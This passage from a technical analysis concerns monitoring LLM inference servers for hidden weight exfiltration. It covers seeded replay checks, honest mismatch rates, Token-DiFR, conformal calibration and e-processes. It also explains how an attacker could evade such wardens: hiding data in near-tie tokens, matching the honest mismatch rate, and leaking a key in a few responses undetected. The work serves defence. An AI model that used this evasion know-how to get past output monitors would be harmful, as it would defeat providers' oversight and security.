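The figure of "just over 0.02" also holds only for long responses. The proof uses a lemma that bounds the chance of finding a response of *k* tokens in which at least a share *p′* of positions offer a choice. The bound is *N* · exp(−*k* · D(*p′* ‖ *p*)), where *N* is the number of queries. For 500 queries and 500-token responses, the bound is about 15% for a response with choices at 5% or more of positions. It falls below one in 1,000 only when *p′* is about 6%, three times 0.02.

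Theorem 5.2 makes stronger assumptions and should give a stronger result. The seed must be longer than the response, and the server receives the random numbers for the next token only after committing to the current one, so it can't look ahead at all. The printed formula is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) · log₂(q − 1) bits per token,

where h(x) = −x · log₂ x − (1 − x) · log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2 this comes to 0.86 bits, about 43 times the limit in Theorem 5.3. Yet the later version still introduces both results as tighter bounds, and the earlier one, where they were Theorems 4.2 and 4.3, called 5.3 the slightly weaker of the two.

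The likely cause is a confusion between two kinds of noise. The printed formula fits a channel that turns a symbol into a different one with probability 1 − *p*. If *q* is 2, such a channel flips 98% of the attacker's bits, so the accomplice can recover most of them by flipping every bit back. But the proof describes a channel in which 98% of the tokens are random from the sender's point of view. Half of those would match the intended bit by chance, so 49% of the bits arrive wrong and the accomplice learns almost nothing. With 49% in place of 98%, the formula gives about 0.0003 bits per token, which does justify the earlier version's description, "very strong".

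| Bound for p = 0.02, q = 2 | Bits per token | Leakage a day at 250 billion tokens | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.86 | 27 GB | 37 days |
| Theorem 5.3 | 0.02 | 625 MB | 4.4 years |
| Theorem 5.2 with 49% errors | 0.0003 | 9 MB | about 300 years |

The gap between the last two rows is the protection gained by preventing the server from looking ahead. A server that knew all the forced positions in advance could plan the message around them and reach the full 0.02 bits, even if the accomplice couldn't tell where the choices had been. An accomplice who has the seed can tell, which removes the extra protection, so a provider should not rely on the 300-year figure unless all the assumptions hold.

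The false-positive rate enters both theorems only through *p* and *q*. A more lenient threshold flags fewer honest tokens but permits a second token at more positions. In tests of four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found honest mismatches at 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. To tolerate nearly all of these, a warden must permit a second token at a share of positions larger than the mismatch rate, because most near-ties produce the same token on both machines. A *p* of 0.02 is therefore plausible for the models with fewer mismatches but may be too low for those with more.

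The accomplice also writes the prompts, and some prompts will produce more near-ties than ordinary conversation does. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how large *p* becomes when an attacker searches for the prompts that produce the most. But they consider both bounds overestimates of what an attacker could leak. An attacker who used every permitted choice freely would pick rare tokens far more often than an honest server, and that pattern might be detectable over a whole response even though each token would pass.

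### Pooled evidence and the square-root law

That pattern becomes clearer as the attacker sends more. Ker's pooled steganalysis, discussed earlier, is designed to detect batch steganography. As *Steganographer Identification* (2019) summarises this strategy, the sender hides data in some or all of *n* possible carriers and leaves any others unchanged. The sender can divide the message in proportion to how much each carrier can safely hold. For a language model, this would mean hiding more data in responses with many near-ties.

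Pooling works because the relative entropies of independent responses add up, which raises Cachin's limit on detection. At 0.01 bits each, 1,000 responses total 10 bits. For a warden with a 1% false-positive rate over the whole batch, the limit rises from 2.7% for one response to 99.9%. With enough responses, the best possible test comes close to the limit, provided the warden knows what both kinds of traffic look like.

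The attacker can compensate by changing each response less. For small changes, relative entropy typically grows with the square of the change, so halving the hidden data in a response cuts the evidence to a quarter. To keep the total evidence over 1,000 responses at 0.01 bits, the attacker must cut the evidence in each by a factor of 1,000, and so the data by a factor of about 32. Together, the 1,000 responses then carry only about 32 times as much hidden data as the original single response.

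Under the square-root law, the amount of data that can be hidden at a fixed risk of detection grows with the square root of the amount of cover data. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example that a carrier four times as large can hold only twice as many hidden bits. If the law applied to a server that could leak 1 GB on its first day at a given risk of detection, the server could leak a total of 10 GB in 100 days at the same risk. Leaking 1 TB would take a million days, compared with 1,000 days at a constant 1 GB a day.

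Whether a patient attacker needs the million days or only the 1,000 depends on several assumptions. The most important is that hiding data changes the distribution at all. In the coin-toss example it doesn't, so a million responses give the warden no more evidence than one. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* explains that Cachin's looser standard for long sequences requires only that the relative entropy divided by the length approach zero. A scheme can meet that standard while the total evidence keeps growing, so a patient warden may still catch it. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt" because its proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions, and cites other models in which hidden data grows in direct proportion to the cover.

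Undetected leakage therefore depends on how closely an attacker can imitate numerical noise. Suppose that honest servers return the second token at one near-tie in ten. An attacker who keeps to that frequency can send at most 0.47 bits per near-tie, and pooling doesn't reveal it if every other feature of the mismatches also looks honest. To send a full bit, the attacker must return the second token half the time, which makes mismatches at near-ties five times as common, and a pooled test would soon detect that. The square-root law limits only what the attacker sends by exceeding the honest mismatch rate, so the attacker can still leak data every day by staying at that rate.

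The choice of statistic also affects how much an attacker can leak. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a warden that only counts mismatches can never detect an attacker who produces as many mismatches as honest inference does. Their test, an e-process, also uses the seeded margin, so an attacker who knows the seed has to keep to the tightest near-ties and has fewer positions to use.

The law also assumes that the warden knows the honest baseline. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) finds the law unusable as it stands for images, because a uniform picture hides data much less safely than a textured one. Responses probably differ in a similar way, with more near-ties in some kinds of text than in others. If a warden cannot distinguish an honest mismatch rate of 1.00% from 1.01%, an attacker can add 25 million mismatches a day to the service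 in the running example indefinitely, so leakage again grows steadily with time. Even if each mismatch carried 20 bits, the attacker would leak about 63 MB a day and need 44 years to steal 1 TB.

However, an attacker could send the 256-bit key from the previous section in 26 responses at 10 bits per response, a rate that no test can detect in the coin-toss example.

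## How often honest outputs fail a replay check

The coin-toss example assumed that numerical noise allows more than one possible token at ten of a response's 500 positions. In tests of four open models, honest responses averaged between 0.8 and 5.5 mismatches. In another test, moving one of the models to a different chip raised its mismatch rate at least twentyfold. A provider therefore has to measure the noise level on its own servers rather than rely on a published figure.

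### How a rounding error becomes a different token

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. All were extremely close to zero, but even a small difference can change which token a model picks when two candidates are nearly tied.

The order of addition changes because a chip divides its work among many cores. When a server handles many requests at once, each core can compute a whole sum. When there are few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations in a language model that involve such sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Results vary with load on ordinary processors and Google's TPUs as well as on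 graphics chips (GPUs).

The verifier processes a response in a single pass, which may also order the sums differently from token-by-token generation. Different chips, different software, or a different number of chips sharing the model can have the same effect.

Mixture-of-experts models may amplify these errors. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can make the router choose a different expert, which then computes something noticeably different. Karvonen and colleagues add that experts can have limited capacity, so the choice of expert for one user's token may depend on other users' requests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues find it plausible that routing amplifies errors, but they treat this as a hypothesis because their experiments didn't isolate its effect.

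Sampling filters can also turn a small error into a large apparent deviation. Many servers discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A top-k filter keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and a top-p filter keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches *p*. If a token falls just inside the cut-off on the production server but just outside it on the verifier, the verifier will treat an honest token as impossible. Karvonen and colleagues found that this happened to between 0.01% and 0.12% of honest tokens in tests with the vLLM serving program. It may also explain why Rinberg and colleagues' score rated about 0.1% of one model's honest tokens as maximally suspicious.

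### Repeated runs of one prompt

In the best-known demonstration of this noise, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B and compared the whole responses. The temperature was zero, so random sampling played no part. With standard vLLM, the lab got 80 different responses, though according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. After making the order of addition independent of batch size, the lab got only one distinct response.

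A few changed tokens can produce eighty versions of a response. A response with seven points where either of two tokens can appear has 128 possible versions, but a replay check would count mismatches only at those points.

Rinberg and colleagues counted forks in their 1,000 seeded runs of one prompt on OpenAI's 4o-mini and found that about 95% of the points they mapped had a single continuation. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on their own vLLM server, the figure was 99.8%. They attribute the difference to load and distributed hardware at the hosted service. That is reasonable, but the two tests also used different models.

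Neither figure is a mismatch rate, because a fork counts once whether the responses split evenly or only one in 1,000 departs from the rest. A point that only one response reaches can't count as a fork, so the many rare branches make the text look more predictable than it is.

### Mismatch rates under replay

Karvonen and colleagues measured mismatches the way a warden would. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts with three models, on several combinations of chips and software, and replayed every answer on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their headline figure, that over 98% of tokens match, holds for most of these combinations but not all. The two models with 8 billion parameters matched on about 99% of tokens in every combination, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, ranged from 95% to nearly 100%.

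Most tokens are so predictable that the seed hardly affects them, so even a 98% match rate is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong seed, 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens still matched.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also counted mismatches per response. They took prompts of up to 512 tokens from a collection of real chats, generated answers of up to 512 tokens, and replayed 250 honest responses for each of four models. Two were mixture-of-experts models, and two were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The table also shows the share of responses that would contain a mismatch if errors were independent and every response had its model's average length, which ranged from about 210 to 450 tokens across models.

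| Model | Type | Tokens with a mismatch | Responses with a mismatch | Same share if errors were independent | Mean mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 57% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 91% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 99% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 5.54 |

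For every model, fewer responses contain a mismatch than we would expect if mismatches were independent. This supports the earlier suspicion that mismatches cluster, although variation in response length would have a similar effect. The ranking of models also depends on whether mismatches are measured per token or per response. Qwen3-32B has a third as many mismatches per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but more of its responses contain at least one, partly because they are longer.

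The server in these tests handled one request at a time, so the mismatches can't have come from changes in load. They more likely came from the difference between generating a response and replaying it in one pass. On a busy server, changes in batch size could cause more mismatches.

The two research groups also got very different results for versions of the same model. In the most closely matched test by Karvonen and colleagues, where one H200 generated the text and another replayed it, Qwen3-30B-A3B mismatched at about 0.1% of tokens, compared with 1.65% in the table. Noise therefore depends on more than the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude the same from their own results and recommend calibrating each deployment separately.

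### Why the location of a mismatch matters

A warden that flagged every response with a mismatch would flag between 41.2% and 87.2% of honest responses from these four models. At those rates, the service in the running example would produce between 206 million and 436 million false alarms a day.

Such an alarm would also be very weak evidence of hidden data. Even if every response with hidden data triggered it, the alarm would raise the odds of hidden data by a factor of at most 2.4 for the model with the lowest false-alarm rate (1 divided by 0.412) and 1.15 for the model with the highest. A check designed to be repeated without limit could still use this signal and keep its lifetime false-alarm rate low, but it would have little power to detect hidden data.

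Counting mismatches helps somewhat but can mislead. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that 99% of tokens matched when the server used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but only 97% matched when an honest server used an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A warden that looked only at the count would find the honest server more suspicious.

The warden can use the seeded margin to judge which mismatches could easily come from noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues sorted token positions into seven groups by margin. In the tightest group, with margins below about 0.04, honest servers produced a mismatch at roughly 10% to 40% of positions, depending on the model. In the widest group, with margins above about 2.2, they did so at fewer than 0.1%. Honest mismatches are thus at least 100 times as common in the tightest group as in the widest.

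Suppose a compromised server alters 1% of its tokens regardless of margin. In a group with narrow margins, where honest noise already causes mismatches at 25% of positions, the mismatch rate rises to about 26%, which is hard to notice. In a group with wide margins and an honest rate of 0.1%, it rises to 1.1%, which stands out because it is 11 times the normal level.

A seed-aware attacker can avoid standing out in this way by keeping to near-ties, at the cost of sending less data.

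Mismatches at wide margins are rare in honest outputs, but they largely determine how strict a warden can be. Both mixture-of-experts models had more of them than the dense models, which makes an attacker's mismatches harder to distinguish from honest ones. Such a mismatch could come from a change of expert or from a token that passes a sampling filter in one run but not the other.

### How mixed hardware widens the honest range

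Most large providers own more than one kind of chip, and the effect of mixing them varies greatly between models. Karvonen and colleagues measured how far each served token's score fell below that of the token the verifier expected, a gap that is zero when the two tokens match. The table gives the 99.9th percentile of this gap for honest tokens, excluding the few that the verifier's filters rejected.

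| Honest server, replayed on one H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens matching | Qwen3-30B-A3B: score gap | Llama 3.1 8B: score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | Nearly 100% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Four H200s sharing the model | 98% | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| One A100 | 97% | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Four A100s sharing the model | 98% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| One H200 with Hugging Face's software | 95% | 5.24 | 0.12 |

Changing the chips made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B or the second 8-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing from an H200 to an A100 raised the gap from 0.01 to 4.02. Four A100s came closer to the reference than one did, so the age of the chip can't be the whole explanation. The number of chips and the routines they run also matter.

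Suppose a provider calibrates its warden for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single H200 and flags the 0.1% of tokens with a gap above 0.01. If it then moves the model to A100s, 1% of honest tokens will have a gap above 0.61, so the warden will flag more than 1% of them. In the running example, the number of honest tokens flagged would rise from 250 million a day to more than 2.5 billion.

Raising the threshold to 4.02 would restore the 0.1% rate on A100s, but the warden would also accept many more altered tokens on every server. In the earlier example with "river", "lake" and "sea", it would accept any of the three words at both positions.

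Karvonen and colleagues found that the check became less sensitive when they pooled honest vLLM results from A100s and H200s. At a false-positive rate below 1%, they could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0 using the average score gap over 10,000 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. A few thousand tokens were enough when the server and the verifier used the same hardware and software.

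A provider can avoid most of the problem by setting a separate threshold for each type of hardware or by replaying each response on matching hardware. It would then need reliable logs of which machine produced each response. Otherwise, an attacker who controls an H200 server could label its responses as coming from an A100 and have them checked against the A100's looser threshold.

### Alarms caused by faults

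When a software bug triggers a false theft alarm, the check has still found a real fault, so a provider should count these alarms separately from those caused by rounding.

In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs affected Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on TPU servers corrupted some outputs, and a hidden compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

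Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the corrupted outputs in more detail. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so an English question might receive an answer with Thai or Chinese characters. The problem began on 25 August, and the company reversed the change on 2 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list the causes of all the quality problems as identified and mitigated until 12 September.

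A replay on correctly configured software would probably have flagged the corrupted answers, because a Thai word in an English reply is very unlikely to be a near-tie. Karvonen and colleagues tested a comparable fault by making the sampler choose at random from the 32 most likely tokens, regardless of their probabilities, at 1% of positions. The verifier's filters rejected about 0.9% of all served tokens, at least seven times the share in any honest vLLM run.

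A verifier with the same misconfiguration or faulty compiler as the production server could reproduce the error and find no mismatch. Running the verifier on different software would catch more bugs, but it would also add the noise shown in the table above, which would be considerable for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A fault can produce far more alarms than a thief would. If a bug affected 16% of the running example's responses for one hour and the warden flagged all of them, there would be about 3.3 million alarms. A security team could look for signs that distinguish a fault from a theft, such as a sudden start after a software update or the same errors across unrelated users. Telling them apart may still take time. Anthropic's bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and user reports didn't point to any single cause.

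If the team raises the threshold until the alarms stop, more hidden data can also pass undetected. The team would do better to fix the bug, discard the affected responses from the calibration set and keep the old threshold.

A server can also differ from the verifier without being broken. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two of the three services that diverged most were using an older template for formatting conversations. If a provider updated its production template but forgot to update the verifier's, a warden would see the same kind of divergence even though nobody was stealing the weights and the answers might be good.

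### Why the rates may not carry over to frontier models

The largest model in either replay study had 32 billion parameters. The results show no simple trend with size, since OLMoE-1B-7B was noisier than the much larger Qwen3-32B. The two mixture-of-experts models tested by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had roughly three to four times the token mismatch rate of the dense ones, but the models also differed in family and software routines. With only four models, the researchers could not separate the effects of these differences.

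The sample was also only 250 responses per model, so the 95% margin of error on the share of Llama-3.2-3B responses with a mismatch is about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to rule out raising an alarm on every mismatch, but not to estimate the very low false-positive rates a provider would want.

Noise would have more chances to cause mismatches in longer answers. At Llama-3.2-3B's rate of 0.40% per token, a 10,000-token answer would contain about 40 mismatches, assuming the rate stays constant. Longer prompts may matter less. Rinberg and colleagues tried prompts of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens and found that the trade-off between false alarms and leakage worsened only slightly. They used 100 prompts and still limited the answers to 500 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long outputs.

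Hardware is probably the largest unknown. Karvonen and colleagues compared two Nvidia chips, but Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. Busy servers also vary their batch sizes constantly, and some use speculative decoding, which neither replay study tested. These conditions could push mismatch rates well above those in the tables. But a provider that replays each response on closely matched equipment might see lower rates, as the 0.1% result for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggests.

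## Tests on fixed batches and whole responses

Up to 87% of honest responses contain a mismatch, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of exfiltration, and a warden has to pool the scores of many tokens before it decides. Rinberg and colleagues suggest adding up token scores over a response, a user's traffic or a period of time, but they don't specify which rule to use. The choice matters because each rule is sensitive to a different pattern of leakage.

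### The mean, the maximum and a high percentile

The score gap from the previous section is zero for a matching token and increases as the mismatch gets worse. The table gives invented gaps for four responses of ten tokens each. With so few scores, the second-highest serves as the 90th percentile.

| Response | Score gaps | Mean | Second-highest | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | eight 0s, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
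| Many small changes | five 0s, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One large change | eight 0s, 0.1, 4.0 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| A few tiny changes | six 0s, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mean and the percentile catch the many small changes, but the maximum misses them because the honest response happens to contain a larger gap. The maximum catches the one large change, which the percentile misses. None of the three rules catches the few tiny changes, roughly the pattern a seed-aware attacker would aim for. Counting mismatches would catch them in this case, since there are four instead of two.

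The mean reveals the one large change only because the response is so short. In a batch of 1,000 otherwise honest tokens, the same change would raise the mean from 0.050 to 0.054. The maximum is not diluted this way, but a larger batch is more likely to contain an extreme score from an honest token. When Karvonen and colleagues served and replayed Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same type of chip, the verifier's sampling filters rejected about one honest token in 10,000. A rejected token has an infinite score gap, and a batch of 10,000 honest tokens has about a 63% chance of containing one.

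Nearly all tokens match in real outputs, so only a very high percentile of the gap is useful. When Karvonen and colleagues stored the same model's weights at 4 bits per number instead of 16, about 7% of tokens mismatched, but the 90th percentile stayed at zero. The 99th percentile rose to 1.35, compared with at most 0.61 on any honest vLLM server.

### Token-DiFR as a batch test

Karvonen and colleagues call their score Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". It limits each gap to a maximum value Δ_max, so that a rejected token counts as a large deviation instead of an infinite one:

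score = min(gap, Δ_max).

The test averages these scores over a batch and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold τ. Its null hypothesis is that the server followed the stated specification and that benign numerical noise explains every difference.

The verifier needs honest batches to set τ. Karvonen and colleagues combined results from the four honest vLLM configurations in the previous section's hardware table. For a 1% false-positive rate per batch, τ is the value that 1% of these batches exceed. The test flags only averages that are too high, so it never flags a server for matching the verifier unusually well.

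They then drew random batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens and tried to tell honest servers from servers with a deliberate fault. The faults included the wrong seed, 4-bit weights, working memory stored at 8 bits, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. They summarised the results with AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

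AUC is also the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% have only a hundredth of the weight in that average. A test that detected nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99, but it would be useless to a provider that could tolerate a rate of only 0.5%.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore also report AUC for false-positive rates below 1% alone. Those figures appear to use a standard rescaling that again gives guessing a score of 0.5. Undoing the rescaling gives the average share of faulty batches caught over that range. The table shows this share for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their hardest model, with the ordinary AUC in brackets.

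| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73% (0.983) | 22% (0.867) | 4% (0.695) | under 1% (0.515) |
| 100 | over 99% (1.000) | 59% (0.978) | 8% (0.832) | under 1% (0.528) |
| 300 | 100% (1.000) | 95% (0.999) | 18% (0.922) | under 1% (0.556) |
| 1,000 | 100% (1.000) | 100% (1.000) | 44% (0.979) | 0% (0.624) |
| 3,000 | 100% (1.000) | 100% (1.000) | 86% (0.998) | 0% (0.702) |
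| 10,000 | 100% (1.000) | 100% (1.000) | 100% (1.000) | 0% (0.769) |

Karvonen and colleagues report an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but at false-positive rates below 1% the test still misses about one faulty batch in 20 at that size. For 8-bit working memory at 1,000 tokens, the AUC is 0.979, but the test detects fewer than half of the faulty batches.

The temperature column is the clearest case, since the AUC keeps rising while the test catches nothing. The mix of hardware probably explains this. If the faulty server's batches scored above nearly all honest ones from three of the four configurations but below those from the fourth, a single A100, the AUC would be about 0.75. But the highest 1% of honest batches would all come from the A100, so a threshold that flagged only that 1% would never catch the fault. When the hardware matched, the test did catch it.

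A companion test by Karvonen and colleagues also shows that a high AUC can be misleading. The test compares numbers from inside the model instead of tokens, so by design it can't detect which seed the sampler used. It still reached an AUC of 0.87 for the wrong seed with 16 tokens, but it caught under 2% of wrong-seed cases at false-positive rates below 1%. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers can partly learn to recognise a server's hardware, because each faulty server used one setup while the honest baseline mixed several.

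Detection was easier on the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The test detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, and 8-bit working memory within 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, even with the mixed honest baseline.

At a false-positive rate of 1% per batch, the running example's 25 million daily batches of 10,000 tokens would produce 250,000 false alarms a day. The experiment can't establish a much lower rate at that batch size, because the half of the data reserved for testing would fill only about 31 separate batches for each honest configuration of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

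Karvonen and colleagues also built their batches from individual tokens drawn at random from many responses, whereas a warden would receive whole responses, in which honest mismatches tend to cluster. The averages of real batches would therefore vary more, and the warden would need a higher threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

### What tests for faults imply about hidden data

All of these experiments looked for misconfigured servers, and none of the servers was hiding data. A misconfiguration affects every response and isn't designed to avoid detection, whereas an attacker can leave most responses unchanged and choose the least suspicious tokens in the rest.

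Suppose hidden data disturbs the scores as much as 8-bit working memory does, but in only one response in 20. The average score then rises one-twentieth as much. Because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, the warden needs about 400 times as many tokens, or 4 million instead of 10,000. The whole service produces that much text in under two seconds, but few individual users ever would. The honest baseline must also stay steady enough for the warden to detect the smaller rise.

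The fault that most resembles hidden data is a milder version of the sampling bug described earlier. At 1% of positions, the sampler picked at random between the two most likely tokens, whereas the earlier bug picked among the 32 most likely. An attacker could use these choices to send at most 0.01 bits per token. At that rate, moving 1 TB through the service in the running example would take almost nine years. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with the mixed honest baseline, the average score did not reveal this bug even with 10,000 tokens.

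Karvonen and colleagues then changed only the pooling rule. They set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaged what remained, so that only rare, large deviations counted. The test then separated buggy batches of 10,000 tokens from honest ones perfectly at a 1% false-positive rate. This result is encouraging for detecting an attacker who makes a few careless changes, but an attacker who keeps to near-ties produces no large deviations.

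They recommend running several pooling rules side by side because each takes little compute. But five rules with a 1% false-positive rate each could together flag up to 5% of honest batches, so a provider that wants 1% overall would have to run each at about 0.2%.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each fault, using examples of that fault, and tried several limits on the largest scores. Choosing the right limit sometimes cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five. A warden has no examples of the attack it will face, so it may choose a poor limit.

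In one experiment, the researchers tried to disguise a faulty Llama 3.1 8B server by adjusting its temperature until its text was, on average, exactly as predictable as honest text. A test that ignored the seed then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the fault. The researchers designed the disguise to fool the test without the seed, so the result is little evidence of how Token-DiFR would perform against an attacker who tries to keep the Token-DiFR average low.

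They also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold: create a small fault on purpose and treat any deviation up to that size as benign. This is convenient for checking quality but risky for guarding against theft. With 8-bit working memory, about 4% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens mismatched. If a provider tolerated that much, an attacker could alter a similar share of tokens by similar amounts without triggering the test.

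### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses scores from honest outputs to guarantee an upper limit on the false-positive rate, without assuming how the scores are distributed.

Suppose a provider has scored 99 honest responses and a new one arrives. If the new response is also honest and was produced under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A warden that flags a response only when it scores above all 99 therefore has a false-positive rate of 1%, whatever the scores measure.

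With *n* honest scores, the general formula is

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

Flagging the response when *p* is at most α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. According to *GridAnchor* (2026), which applies the method to messages in automated energy systems, this guarantee requires the honest scores and the new honest score to be exchangeable. Scores are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Changing hardware between calibration and use would break this condition.

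Because *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), any rank test that can flag something has a false-positive rate of at least that value. With 500 honest responses, the minimum is about 0.2%. A rate of one in a million requires 999,999 honest responses.

The number was about 3 million in an earlier section because the goal there was 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a million. The conformal guarantee is weaker, since it averages over all the calibration sets a provider could have collected. A provider with 99 honest scores has about a 5% chance of a true false-positive rate above 3%, because those scores may happen to be low and make its threshold too low. The average rate over many such providers is 1%.

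A test can also meet a limit on its overall false-positive rate while falsely flagging some kinds of text far more often than others. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. Suppose a test falsely flags 0.1% of low-entropy tokens and 1.9% of high-entropy tokens, and each kind makes up half of all tokens. The overall rate is 1%, but someone who asks for poems may trigger far more false alarms than someone who asks for standard code.

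A provider can correct this by sorting tokens into groups by entropy and ranking each new token only against honest tokens from its own group. *GridAnchor* does the same with six types of claim. Each group then needs enough calibration data of its own. If a provider splits 250,000 calibration tokens evenly into ten groups, the lowest false-alarm rate it can set within a group rises from about 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 25,000. Equal false-alarm rates across groups don't guarantee the least leakage. In this example, the warden would have to become more lenient with high-entropy tokens, where an attacker has the most plausible alternatives.

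Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this problem in a companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, due to appear in December 2026. They say their method equalises the per-token false-alarm rate across entropy levels, using the same threat model and collection of chats as their other work. It also adds a test for each response, which controls the chance of a false alarm for a single check but not for indefinite monitoring.

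Testing a whole response instead of a single token requires some correction for the number of tokens tested. *GridAnchor* applies a standard correction to the claims in its messages. Given a chosen error level *q*, it sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th value is at most *q·i/m*, and flags the claims with the *i* smallest values. It flags a message if any claim in it is flagged.

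For a response of 500 tokens with *q* at 1%, this rule would let a single token trigger a flag only if its *p* were at most 1 in 50,000, which requires at least 49,999 honest tokens to rank it against. Tokens from the same response are also related to one another, which may weaken the guarantee. Giving each response one score and ranking whole responses avoids that problem, but then each calibration response supplies only one score to rank against.

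### Repeating a fixed test

A 1% false-positive rate applies to one test. If a warden runs the test on 250 independent honest batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The chance passes 50% after 69 batches. At 10,000 tokens per batch, the service in the running example produces 250 batches in less than a second.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found the same problem when they tested single-token alarms. Rinberg and colleagues had proposed labeling a token "dangerous" if its fixed-seed sampling likelihood is very low and it ranks well below the model's leading candidates. They did not say how many dangerous tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised one at the first dangerous token in simulated streams of 250 honest responses. The alarm went off in 98.4% of streams for Llama-3.2-3B and in all streams for the other three models.

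The simulation built each stream by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 honest responses, so a rate of 98.4% implies that only about four of them contained a dangerous token. A false-positive rate of about 1.6% per response was enough to make a false alarm almost certain.

The same alarm never went off when the attacker did not know the seed. That attacker always chose from the model's top candidates, so none of the altered tokens ranked low enough to count as dangerous. In honest outputs, noise occasionally caused a mismatch at a low-ranked token, which did count as dangerous.

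Using one growing batch instead of many separate ones doesn't solve the problem. If the warden recalculates the average after every response and compares it with a threshold designed for a single test, each comparison is another chance for a false alarm.

A provider that knows in advance how many tests it will run can divide its acceptable false-alarm rate among them. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 1% over 250 tests, it can run each at 0.004%. A conformal test at that rate needs at least 24,999 honest batches for calibration. After the 250 tests, the provider can't run more at that rate and still guarantee the 1% limit.

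With less calibration data, far fewer tests fit within the false-positive allowance. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had 250 calibration responses per model. A conformal test using all 250 would have had a minimum false-positive rate of about 0.4%, so only two tests would have fit within a 1% total. An e-process avoids this limit by accumulating evidence across responses instead of starting a new test for each one.

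## Tests that can be checked after every response

An e-process works like a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each response, stakes part of it on that response looking suspicious. If the server is honest, the gambler makes no profit on average, so a large fortune is evidence of dishonesty. The warden raises an alarm when the fortune reaches a fixed level.

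*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this approach with ordinary tests, which lose their guarantee when someone keeps checking the data and stops at the first significant result. It cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to looking at significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The gambler can check his fortune as often as he likes because, if he can't borrow, no choice of when to stop turns unfavourable odds into favourable ones.

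Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues apply this idea to replay, with a limit of 1% on the chance that the warden ever raises a false alarm.

### Seven events to bet on

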